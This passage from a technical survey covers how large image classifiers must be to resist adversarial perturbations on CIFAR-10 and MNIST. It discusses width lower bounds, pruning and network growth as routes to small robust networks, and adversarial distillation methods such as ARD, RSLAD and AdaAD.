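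The squared distance from e_j to the null space equals the squared length of its projection onto the space spanned by the matrix's rows. That space has at most m dimensions, so these squared lengths add up to at most m over all d unit vectors. At least one of them is no more than m/d, which gives

$$\rho\le\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad m\ge\rho^2 d$$

With d = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the first layer needs at least nine neurons, whereas the clean task needs one. Adding distant points to the example, or using fewer unit vectors, gives a minimum width of ρ² min(N − 1, d) for any N.

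The same minimum width holds in the ℓ∞ norm up to ρ = ½, where it jumps to min(N − 1, d). If the first layer's weight matrix maps some non-zero vector to zero, that vector can be scaled so that its largest coordinate, say the jth, is ½. It then differs from e_j by at most ½ in every coordinate, so ρ cannot exceed ½. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, had already proved that the width must be at least d when ρ is 0.8 or more and N exceeds d.

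In a fully connected first layer, each neuron has d weights, so the network needs at least about ρ²d² parameters. This count does not apply to convolutional networks, which reuse their weights. The first layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 1,728 weights but turns 3,072 input values into 65,536 outputs, so it can easily have enough outputs to preserve every input direction.

### Projecting the data to fewer dimensions

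A first layer with about ρ²d neurons is also enough, up to logarithmic factors, when N is larger than d. Kim and colleagues project the data from d dimensions to m. As with the bump functions for the law of robustness, the distances between points shrink by a factor of about √(m/d), but the balls keep their radius. With the constants in their proof, balls with different labels stay apart if

$$\rho\le\frac25\sqrt{\frac md}$$

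For d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.1, this takes 192 dimensions. For ρ = 0.3, it takes 1,728.

Even for very small balls, m has to grow with the logarithm of N. A random projection to m dimensions shrinks any given distance by an additional factor t with a probability of roughly t^m. Among about N² pairs of points, the worst-affected pair is therefore likely to shrink by an additional factor of about N^(−2/m). Egosi and colleagues proved upper and lower limits showing that, for a network of width k, the largest ρ that works for every dataset falls as about N^(−2/k). With a constant width of 12, the balls must therefore shrink as the dataset grows, but a width proportional to log N avoids this.

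For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, the constants leave a large gap between the upper and lower bounds on width. In the Euclidean norm, the theorem guarantees that a width of 28 is enough for ρ up to about 0.001, while its lower bound rules out only widths of one and two.

Kim and colleagues also showed that when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), robust memorization takes only about √N parameters in total, the same as ordinary memorization. They project the data to about log N dimensions, lay a grid over it, and shift the grid until every ball fits inside a single cell. The rest of the network then only has to memorize a label for each numbered cell.

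For CIFAR-10, this limit on ρ is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one brightness level in one pixel value, corresponds to a Euclidean ρ of at least 0.0007. Robustness therefore comes without extra parameters only for changes thousands of times smaller than that.

As ρ rises from this limit to 1/(5√d), or 0.0036 for CIFAR-10, the number of parameters grows as N d^(1/4) √ρ. In this range, the ReLU network may give the wrong answer in an arbitrarily small part of each ball. A random perturbation would almost never land there, but an attacker who uses gradients searches for such places.

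For larger ρ, the construction has no errors and uses about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. For CIFAR-10, this is 47 million parameters at a Euclidean ρ of 0.1 and 3.8 billion at 0.3. As ρ approaches 1, the count rises to Nd², or 470 billion. This is about the size of the network that Yu and colleagues built to work for every ρ below 1, which is about as wide as the input and carries a copy of the input through roughly N layers.

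Most of the weights in such a network are zeros, because copying d values to the next layer takes only d of the d² entries in the weight matrix. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only non-zero weights. Their network needs about Nd of these for any ρ below ½, in both the Euclidean and the ℓ∞ norm.

### The bounds for CIFAR-10

With a half-separation of 27 brightness levels, each ℓ∞ budget corresponds to a value of ρ. The table applies Kim and colleagues' ℓ∞ bound to fully connected networks with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072:

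| Budget | ρ | Neurons required in the first layer | Parameters in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.04 | 5 | 15,000 |
| 4/255 | 0.15 | 68 | 209,000 |
| 8/255 | 0.30 | 270 | 830,000 |
| 12/255 | 0.44 | 607 | 1.87 million |
| 16/255 | 0.59 | 3,072 | 9.44 million |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the lower bound is 0.83 million parameters. Li and colleagues' construction gives an upper bound of about Nd = 154 million non-zero weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. MobileNetV2, ResNet-18 and the wide ResNet of 2017 all fall between these bounds. The wide ResNet, with 46 million parameters, classified every attacked training image correctly. The simple ResNet, with 0.46 million, is below the lower bound and did not fit its attacked training images.

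The agreement for the simple ResNet is partly a coincidence. The lower bound applies to a dataset of unit vectors with the same N, d and ρ as CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 may need fewer parameters. Both ResNets are also convolutional, so the count for a fully connected first layer does not apply to them.

In a small experiment in *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) measured more directly how many weights a network needs to fit attacked images. They took an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 64 units, permanently set randomly chosen weights to zero, and searched for the smallest number of remaining weights with which the network could still memorize the training data. Memorizing adversarial examples always took more weights than memorizing clean images. But the network only had to fit one fixed perturbation of each image, which is much easier than fitting every perturbation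 in a ball around it.

### From training images to new images

A network that is correct on a ball around every training image may still fail on new images, which usually lie outside all of those balls. *Generalizablity of Memorization Neural Network* (2024) proves that memorizing networks need a width of at least d to generalize, even without an attacker. This rules out the narrow networks with √N parameters.

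If the classes as a whole are separated, a perfectly robust classifier exists. The one Yang and colleagues define measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classification stays correct. With r at 27 brightness levels, this classifier would withstand any attack within the CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

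Yang and colleagues point out that they measured only the images in the datasets, so two classes could be closer together than their measurements show. The classifier also needs every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which can misclassify even clean images. As *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes, an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the training examples of its own class.

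Class separation is also a poor guide to how much perturbation to use in training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when the training radius was less than a fifth of the radius that class separation suggests.

### Simple classes that need exponentially large networks

Even when a robust classifier exists, a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. Li and colleagues showed that some classes, though separated, are so interwoven that even clean classification takes a number of parameters exponential in d. Photographs can't be that difficult to classify, since ordinary networks do it well.

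The team therefore studied linearly separable classes. A linear classifier with d + 1 parameters solves the clean task, and a fast algorithm can learn it from examples. They proved that the robust task can still require a network exponentially large in d.

The proof extends Mądry and colleagues' picture of coloured points on either side of a line to d dimensions. A plane through the middle of a d-dimensional cube has a grid with K positions along each of its d − 1 directions. Each grid position has either a red point a tiny distance above the plane or a blue point the same distance below it. The plane therefore separates the colours. Points of different colours are also well separated from each other, because they are always at different grid positions.

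Because an attacker can push any point onto the plane, a robust classifier must give each grid position on the plane the colour of its point. There are K^(d−1) positions, and their colours can follow any pattern, so an architecture that can classify every pattern robustly has a VC dimension of at least K^(d−1).

Different patterns might suit different architectures. Li and colleagues cover this case by embedding all networks with M parameters in a single larger one, which has about M³ parameters and a VC dimension of at most about M⁶. It follows that

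$$M\;\gtrsim\;K^{(d-1)/6}$$

The distance from the plane can be arbitrarily small, so the result holds for any perturbation budget above zero. A counting argument shows that even if networks only have to get 90% of the grid positions right for every pattern, they still need a VC dimension of at least 0.05 × K^(d−1).

The smallest distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, which allows K = 4 positions along each direction. With d = 3,072, the formula then requires more than 10³⁰⁰ parameters.

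### Data with few independent directions

Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Li and colleagues therefore also considered data on a curved surface of intrinsic dimension k, where k is much smaller than d. The sufficient number of parameters then grows exponentially with k instead of d, apart from a factor of log d in the exponent. They also proved a lower bound that grows exponentially with k, so the exponential growth remains even for low-dimensional data.

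The upper bound assumes that the attacker's images stay on the surface. This makes the defender's task easier than it is in practice, because PGD can change pixels in ways that never occur among natural photographs.

These bounds say almost nothing about a dataset like CIFAR-10. Suppose k is 30, the rough guess used earlier for its effective dimension. With class distance s, the lower bound is of order

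$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

Since s√(d/k) is 0.212 × 10.1 ≈ 2.1, the expression is far below one parameter. It rises above one only when k exceeds about 138. At 8/255, the upper bound is about 10⁸⁶ parameters, even without the factor of log d.

### What the worst case implies for photographs

The exponential theorem shows that a simple clean task and well-separated classes do not guarantee that a small network can be robust. Any proof that a small network can classify photographs robustly would have to use some further property of photographs. The theorem does not rule out such a property, and Li and colleagues warn that real data may have structure their assumptions leave out.

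The grid in the proof has 4^3071 positions, or about 10^1849, and the colour at each is unrelated to the colours around it. Natural classes are probably far more regular. The theorem also concerns an entire distribution, which is much harder to fit than a finite test set. If all 60,000 training and test images in CIFAR-10 are as well separated as the measured pairs, Li and colleagues' construction can robustly fit them with about 184 million non-zero weights. The construction would need the test labels, so this figure doesn't show how many weights a network needs to learn robust classification from the training set alone.

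Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images to training methods that generalize poorly. They found that adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two robust training methods. Li and colleagues instead conjecture that the gap comes from a more fundamental limit on what practical networks can represent.

Later results support Yang and colleagues' view for much of the gap. Better synthetic images and training recipes made the 36-million-parameter WideResNet far more robust without enlarging it, so its capacity had not limited it to its earlier score. But the best networks still fail on about a quarter of attacked test images, and limited capacity could explain some of those failures.

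Even when a network has enough parameters, weights that make it robust may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that computing robust memorizing networks with certain simple structures is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to succeed on every dataset.

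## Whether small networks lack a robust solution or training misses it

The collapse of the smallest networks in 2017 could mean either that small networks lack a robust solution or that training misses it. A larger network would fix the first problem, and a better training method would fix the second. Failed training runs, however many, can't prove that no robust solution exists, but a single robust network of the same size and shape proves that one does. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to get small robust networks, such as raising the perturbation budget gradually, cutting small networks out of large ones, and growing networks during training.

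### How the budget changes the loss surface

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the min-max loss varies with a network's weights. Their simplest example has one weight θ, one training input x = 1, and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). A negative θ gives a low loss, so training should push θ below zero. An attacker who can move x by up to ε chooses x + ε when θ is positive and x − ε when θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss near θ = 0 is therefore

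$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\ \text{ just below zero}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\ \text{ just above zero}$$

With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Gradient descent still moves θ in the right direction, but the gradient drops to a quarter of its size when θ crosses zero. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so gradient descent moves θ toward zero from either side, and the best model, at θ = 0, ignores its input.

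Both effects occur in larger models. For linear classifiers with several classes, Liu and colleagues proved that setting all the weights to zero is optimal once the budget is large enough. For nonlinear networks, they proved that the gradients at two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂ can differ by as much as

$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The two constants measure how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the input. The second term remains even when the two settings of the weights are almost identical, because the worst perturbation can jump from one side of the box to the other. A gradient step that helps at one setting may therefore hurt at a nearby one.

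Liu and colleagues observed how the perturbation budget affected training in a ResNet-18 of half the usual width on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, and the weights stayed close to their initial values. By the end, larger budgets produced larger gradients, so the weights kept fluctuating. The loss also curved more sharply around the final weights when the budget was larger.

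Narrow networks can also fail to train because their units die. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training favours dead units because small perturbations can't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the earlier layers receive no gradient and the later ones give the same output for every image. This is more likely in small networks because their layers have fewer units. It may be why some of the smallest networks of 2017 gave every digit the same label.

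### Raising the budget gradually

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues start with ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and raise ε to the full budget over many epochs (passes over the training data). In their linear schedule, ε reaches the full budget halfway through training and then stays there.

Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with the same layer sizes as in the 2017 experiments but a larger perturbation budget, 0.4 instead of 0.3. With a constant budget, as in ordinary adversarial training, the networks at capacity scales 2 and 4 (52,506 and 206,954 parameters) failed to train. With a gradually rising budget, both learned and reached competitive accuracy, according to published curves without printed values. The two networks therefore had robust solutions that ordinary adversarial training missed. No classifier could withstand every attack on every training image at this budget, because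 0.4 is more than half the smallest distance between MNIST images with different labels (0.737).

The benefit is much smaller for networks that train successfully anyway. The half-width ResNet-18, which has about 2.8 million parameters, improved from 42.7% to 44.3% accuracy against 100 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. A small VGG network gained only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, but 4.7 points of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues also reported robust accuracies near 50% for ResNet-18, but those results combine the predictions of three networks, which triples the computation needed to classify an image.

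Gradually raising the learning rate did not work as well as raising the budget. The MNIST network was less robust at the lowest learning rate, and some runs failed to converge at higher ones.

### Training error on attacked images

A network that makes many mistakes on its attacked training images is underfitting, even if it does still worse on test images. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) recorded this training error for networks of several sizes over 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 can fit all the clean training images. With PGD training at 8/255, the networks' error on attacked training images remained well above zero, and adding many more parameters reduced it by only a small factor. ResNet-18's error also rose steeply as the perturbation budget increased, and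 at 16/255 the network struggled to fit even the clean training images.

Zhang and colleagues blame insufficient capacity, because adversarial training has to smooth the function over a region whose volume grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Their formula, (1 + ε)^d, gives a factor of about 10⁴¹ for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. But volume is a poor measure of difficulty, because a constant function is smooth over a region of any size and needs no capacity.

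The training errors show that networks the size of ResNet-18 underfit, but not whether these networks lack a robust solution or training fails to find it. Zhang and colleagues note that either far more parameters or long enough training could bring the error close to zero. Larger networks are also easier to train, so the fall in error with size is consistent with both explanations.

To make better use of limited capacity, the team gave more weight to training images that PGD can fool in a few steps. This raised a WideResNet-32-10's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% without adding parameters. However, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, both with and without the reweighting. A large gain under PGD can therefore come from a method that mainly helps against PGD.

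### Cutting a small network out of a large one

Pruning offers a more direct test. Ye and colleagues trained large networks adversarially while gradually removing whole filters, then compared the results with equally small networks trained from scratch. During PGD training, a penalty pulls the weights towards a pruned copy of the network. The method alternates this training with updates to the copy, which keep the filters with the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Every layer loses the same proportion of filters, so the final network has the same shape as the one trained from scratch.

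The table gives robust accuracy under PGD. The pruned figure is the best result from several starting sizes, and the large network has scale 16 and was trained from scratch. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the share of the gap between the small and large networks that pruning closes.

| Small network | Parameters | From scratch | Pruned | Large network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
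| MNIST, convolutional | 13,514 | 11.35% | 92.16% | 94.65% | 97% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 52,506 | 11.35% | 93.93% | 94.65% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | 10.00% | 32.41% | 38.65% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 245,000 | 33.29% | 35.55% | 38.65% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 45,000 | 34.40% | 38.01% | 49.31% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.18 million | 42.45% | 43.17% | 49.31% | 10% |
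| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.70 million | 44.99% | 47.19% | 49.31% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2.80 million | 47.28% | 48.00% | 49.31% | 35% |

The smallest MNIST network can reach 92% robust accuracy with its 13,514 parameters, so its collapse when trained from scratch was almost entirely a failure of optimization. The result of pruning also depends on the size of the starting network. Pruning from scale 8 gave 92.16%, and pruning from scale 16 gave 87.79%. Pruning from scale 2 gave 11.35%, because the scale-2 network had itself collapsed.

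The ResNets, by contrast, all learned something when trained from scratch, and pruning improved their robust accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.6 points. The smallest pruned ResNet was still 11 points less robust than the full-width one. Pruning improved the smallest ResNet's clean accuracy more, from 57.16% to 64.52%.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether good initial weights explain the benefit of pruning. They initialized small MNIST networks with weights from larger ones and trained them without pruning. The smallest network collapsed every time. The network at scale 2 reached 90.19% with weights from scale 8, but collapsed with weights from scale 4 or 16. Extra filters during training seem to matter more than the initial weights.

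### Learning which weights to keep

Removing individual weights instead of whole filters allows much heavier pruning. The usual method removes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead chooses which weights to remove by minimizing the adversarial loss. It freezes the weights of a robust network and gives each one an importance score. The network uses only the weights with the highest scores, but gradient descent updates all the scores, so a removed weight can return. After 20 epochs, *HYDRA* fixes the selection and adversarially trains the remaining weights for 100 epochs.

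When Sehwag and colleagues set the initial scores at random, the networks with 90% of their weights removed were no more robust than ones trained from scratch. The method worked much better when each score started in proportion to its weight.

They tested it on VGG-16, which has about 15 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 51.9% before pruning. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

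| Weights removed | Weights left | From scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA | Gap closed by HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 million | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 62% |
| 95% | 0.75 million | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.15 million | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 63% |

HYDRA closes about two thirds of the gap at every sparsity. This share is not directly comparable with the ResNet results of Ye and colleagues, because HYDRA also chooses where the connections go. Some of its advantage may come from better placement of the weights rather than better values.

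Wider networks tolerate pruning better. A WideResNet-28-10 lost only 0.3 points when HYDRA removed 90% of its weights, leaving about 3.6 million. MobileNetV2 still reached 26.4% robust accuracy when HYDRA kept only 1% of its weights, or about 23,000, but fell to 10.0% with Ye and colleagues' method at the same sparsity.

Sehwag and colleagues found robust networks inside one that was not robust. An ordinarily trained VGG-16 had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They removed half of its weights, left the rest unchanged, and obtained a network with 43.5% robust accuracy. That network still had over seven million weights, so the result is weak evidence about the smallest networks, but it shows that ordinary training can end near robust solutions without reaching them.

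HYDRA's lead over simpler pruning may not hold up in general. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning methods designed for robustness have brought only marginal benefits over pruning by weight size in systematic benchmarks, including the one in the survey *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024). But the case for pruning as a route to small robust networks doesn't depend on HYDRA's lead, because removing the smallest weights also beat training from scratch at every sparsity in the table, by 9.5 points at the highest.

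### Scattered zeros and missing channels

HYDRA leaves its zeros scattered through the network, and phones gain little speed from that. Standard software for convolutions multiplies whole blocks of weights, zeros included. The file does get smaller, but it has to record where the remaining weights are. At 99% sparsity, this takes about eight bits per weight, as much as an 8-bit weight itself, so the file shrinks about 50-fold rather than 100-fold. (Storing the remaining weights in 8 bits cost Sehwag and colleagues less than half a point of accuracy.)

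Removing whole filters produces a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any device, but it usually reduces robustness more than removing individual weights does. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters, and with them about three quarters of its weights, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with pruning by size. Removing 90% of the weights individually had lowered it by only 2.4 points. Ye and colleagues also found that, of three pruning schemes, removing filters gave the lowest accuracy and removing individual weights the highest.

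The size of the loss depends on how the filters are removed. Ye and colleagues halved the width of ResNet-18 and ended only 1.3 points below the full network. They removed the filters during adversarial training, whereas Sehwag and colleagues removed them in a single pruning step. The architectures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason for phone developers to prune filters gradually.

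### Weak directions in compressible networks

Compression can also make a network less robust for reasons unrelated to its parameter count. Barsbey and colleagues call a layer compressible if a few of its neurons, or a few directions in its weight matrix, account for most of the matrix's magnitude. Such a layer is easy to prune, but it can strongly amplify certain perturbations.

Consider a weight matrix W with k equal non-zero singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. Its largest stretching factor is

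$$\|W\|_2=\frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If this sum is 100 and k = 100, the layer doesn't stretch any input. If the same total is concentrated in four directions, the layer stretches perturbations along them fivefold. Barsbey and colleagues proved upper bounds of this type for less regular matrices, and for layers where a few neurons dominate. They then combined the layers' bounds to limit the Lipschitz constant of a whole network.

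Their experiments support the prediction. They used a penalty to make a ResNet-18 more compressible without removing any parameters. As compressibility rose, robust accuracy fell, even with adversarial training at 8/255. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images.

The compressible ResNet-18 was less robust than the ordinary one before pruning, but it kept its accuracy better as filters were removed, and so was more robust after heavy pruning. Barsbey and colleagues reduced the damage by letting the pruning ratio vary between layers and by keeping the largest filters similar in size. They recommend combining moderate pruning with distillation or quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits).

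Because of the weak directions, a pruned network may be less robust than its size allows. The remaining gap in robustness between the pruned network and the large original is therefore an upper limit on how much robustness is lost through reduced capacity.

### Growing a network to full size

*GRAPE*, by Zhiyuan Ye and colleagues, approaches the same question from the opposite direction, by growing a small network. It starts with a ResNet-18 whose blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width. Each growth step widens one block by about 15%, and ten such steps bring a block to its standard width. The connections leading out of the new channels start at zero, so adding the channels doesn't change the network's outputs.

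GRAPE combines growth with weight smoothing, which trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. Smoothing steers training away from the sharp minima that Liu and colleagues found. Separate runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show what each part contributes:

| Training method | Final parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
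| Guided growth only | 75% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Smoothing only | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Smoothing and growth in a fixed order | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Smoothing and guided growth | 79% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Growing the network in a fixed order with smoothing, which ends with the standard ResNet-18, gains 4.8 points over ordinary training. Smoothing alone accounts for 4.35 of these points and growth for the remaining 0.47. Without smoothing, guided growth adds 1.6 points, which suggests that the two methods partly correct the same problem.

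The contribution of growth is small enough to be chance. The study reports a single figure for each method, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, repeated ResNet-18 runs typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points under PGD. The study gives no AutoAttack figures for any of the five networks, and Zhiyuan Ye and colleagues list such tests as future work. The smoothing also gives more weight to vulnerable images, much like Zhang and colleagues' reweighting, whose gains under PGD did not carry over to the Carlini–Wagner attack. Some of the 4.35 points could likewise disappear under other attacks.

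Even if the full gain is real, it doesn't show that poor training hurts small networks more than large ones. Smoothing might improve a large network just as much and leave the gap unchanged. GRAPE's experiments cover only networks around the size of ResNet-18.

### How much of the gap is capacity

When a small network collapses during training, most of its robustness gap comes from training. Pruning a larger network closes 97% to 99% of the gap on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10. When the small network trains normally, pruning a larger one to the same shape closes between a tenth and a half of the gap. HYDRA, which can also select which connections to keep, closes about two thirds. Lack of capacity could account for at most the rest, since better training might close more of the gap.

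For networks of a few million parameters, that remainder is small on CIFAR-10. The pruned ResNet with 2.8 million parameters was 1.3 points less robust than the full ResNet-18, and the pruned WideResNet with about 3.6 million weights was 0.3 points less robust than the original. But both experiments predate the large synthetic datasets. With 100 million synthetic images, the robustness gap between networks of 11 and 267 million parameters was 7.5 points, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Sehwag and colleagues tested how much of such a gap pruning could close.

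Pruning lowers robust accuracy much more on ImageNet, possibly because the network loses capacity. HYDRA removed 95% of ResNet-50's weights, leaving about 1.3 million, and robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 32.0% to 21.4%. With 99% removed, it fell to 13.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 60.2% to 47.1% and then to 31.5%, so these networks had also become too small, or too hard to train, for the clean task.

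## Distilling robustness from a large network into a small one

In distillation, a large robust network (the teacher) computes class probabilities for the training images, and a small network (the student) learns to reproduce those probabilities even when an attacker alters the images. Unlike pruning, which keeps some of the large network's weights, distillation uses only its outputs, so the two networks can have different architectures. A phone stores and runs only the student, so distillation adds nothing to the file size or the time needed to classify an image.

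### One training step

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called RSLAD, whose training step is typical. The program draws 128 images, and the teacher computes class probabilities for each clean image. These probabilities, called soft labels, replace the hard labels, which name a single class. PGD then attacks each image as in ordinary adversarial training, except that it pushes the student's output away from the soft label. Finally, the program updates the student's weights, but not the teacher's, to bring the student's outputs on the clean and attacked images closer to the soft label.

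The usual measure of the difference between the two outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)=\sum_c T_c\log\frac{T_c}{S_c}$$

Here T_c and S_c are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to class c. The divergence is zero when the outputs match. If the teacher assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class y, the sum reduces to −log S_y, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Adversarial training is therefore the special case in which the teacher does this for every input.

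### The losses of ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the method known as ARD. AdaAD comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*. In the table, x is the clean image, x′ the attacked image, y the hard label and CE the cross-entropy loss:

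| Method | The attack maximizes | Training minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CE(y, S(x′)) | CE(y, S(x′)) |
| ARD | CE(y, S(x′)) | (1 − α) CE(y, S(x)) + α t² KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) |
| RSLAD | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) | (1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) |
| AdaAD | KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) | (1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) |

ARD trains the student on soft labels but uses hard labels to generate the attacks. The weight α sets the balance between clean and attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the clean term. They also divided the logits of both networks by a temperature t of 30, which makes the probabilities more even.

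RSLAD removes the hard labels and sets the temperature to 1. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ARD for as long as with RSLAD, and it reached 49.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing only ARD's training attack with RSLAD's raised accuracy to 50.35%, replacing only the training loss raised it to 49.94%, and replacing both raised it to 51.49%.

In ARD and RSLAD, the student has to give the same output everywhere in the box around an image. The teacher's output varies within that box, so the student has to be flatter than the teacher. AdaAD compares the two networks at the same attacked image, so the student only has to match the teacher's variation. The attack maximizes the difference between their outputs, which requires gradients from both networks at every PGD step. This slows training when the teacher is large, but AdaAD's robustness drops significantly if PGD attacks the student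 alone, according to *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023).

That paper also adds a term called IGDM to AdaAD. The term compares how much the student's and teacher's outputs change between x + δ and x − δ. Each change approximates the slope of that network's output in the direction of the attack, so the student learns to match the teacher's slope as well as its probabilities.

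### Why soft labels may suit a small network

Suppose a photograph shows a cat that could pass for a dog. The teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, "dog" 0.25 and each of the other eight classes 0.025. If the student gives the same probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the "cat" logit is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 under the hard label, so training keeps adjusting the weights to raise the cat's probability on every attacked version of the image. Under the soft label, which is the teacher's own output, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the weights.

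The choice between hard and soft labels matters more for a small student, because it cannot fit every attacked image with high confidence. Hard labels make the student use capacity on ambiguous images that it may never classify robustly. Soft labels give it a target it is more likely to reach, and they also show which classes resemble each other.

The benefit of soft labels depends on their source. Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the RSLAD loss and three kinds of soft label. Labels from a robust teacher gave 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, hard labels softened by a fixed formula gave 47.88%, and labels from an ordinarily trained teacher gave 42.87%. The last result was worse than standard adversarial training with hard labels, which gave 45.83%.

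### The teacher has to be robust

Goldblum and colleagues also trained students by distillation on clean images alone, so any robustness must have come from the teacher's labels. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, the ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students classified over 93% of clean images correctly but 0.0% under 20-step PGD. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, the students' accuracy under the same attack was 40.13% and 38.21%, compared with 44.46% for the teacher.

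A WideResNet-34-10 that scored 56.61% was a much worse teacher in this test, and its MobileNetV2 student scored only 21.69%. Adding hard-label training also reduced robustness. When hard labels made up just 5% of the loss, the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student with the ResNet-18 teacher fell from 38.21% to 9.65%, while its clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%.

Distillation is far more dependable when the student is attacked during training, as in adversarially robust distillation (ARD). With ARD, MobileNetV2 reached 50.42% robust accuracy from the WideResNet teacher and 50.22% from the ResNet-18 teacher, compared with 46.90% after ordinary adversarial training. ARD and adversarial training each took about 41 hours on one GPU, excluding the time to train ARD's teacher.

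### Results for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, compared these methods using the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.33% robust accuracy. The teacher was trained with a variant of adversarial training called ST, so the ST row shows what the same recipe achieves without distillation. Robust accuracy is for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, robust |
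|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES | 82.17% | 49.18% | 80.98% | 46.51% |
| ST | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 83.78% | 52.65% | 81.48% | 50.34% |

Distillation raised robust accuracy without the usual loss of clean accuracy. MobileNetV2, for instance, gained about three points in both when RSLAD replaced ST. The RSLAD results are close to the original ones, 51.49% for ResNet-18 and 50.17% for MobileNetV2.

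The gain depends heavily on the baseline. PGD training of ResNet-18 gave 48.04% here but 45.83% in the RSLAD paper, so the same student result is a gain of 3.5 points over the first baseline and 5.7 over the second. ARD did no better than ST for ResNet-18.

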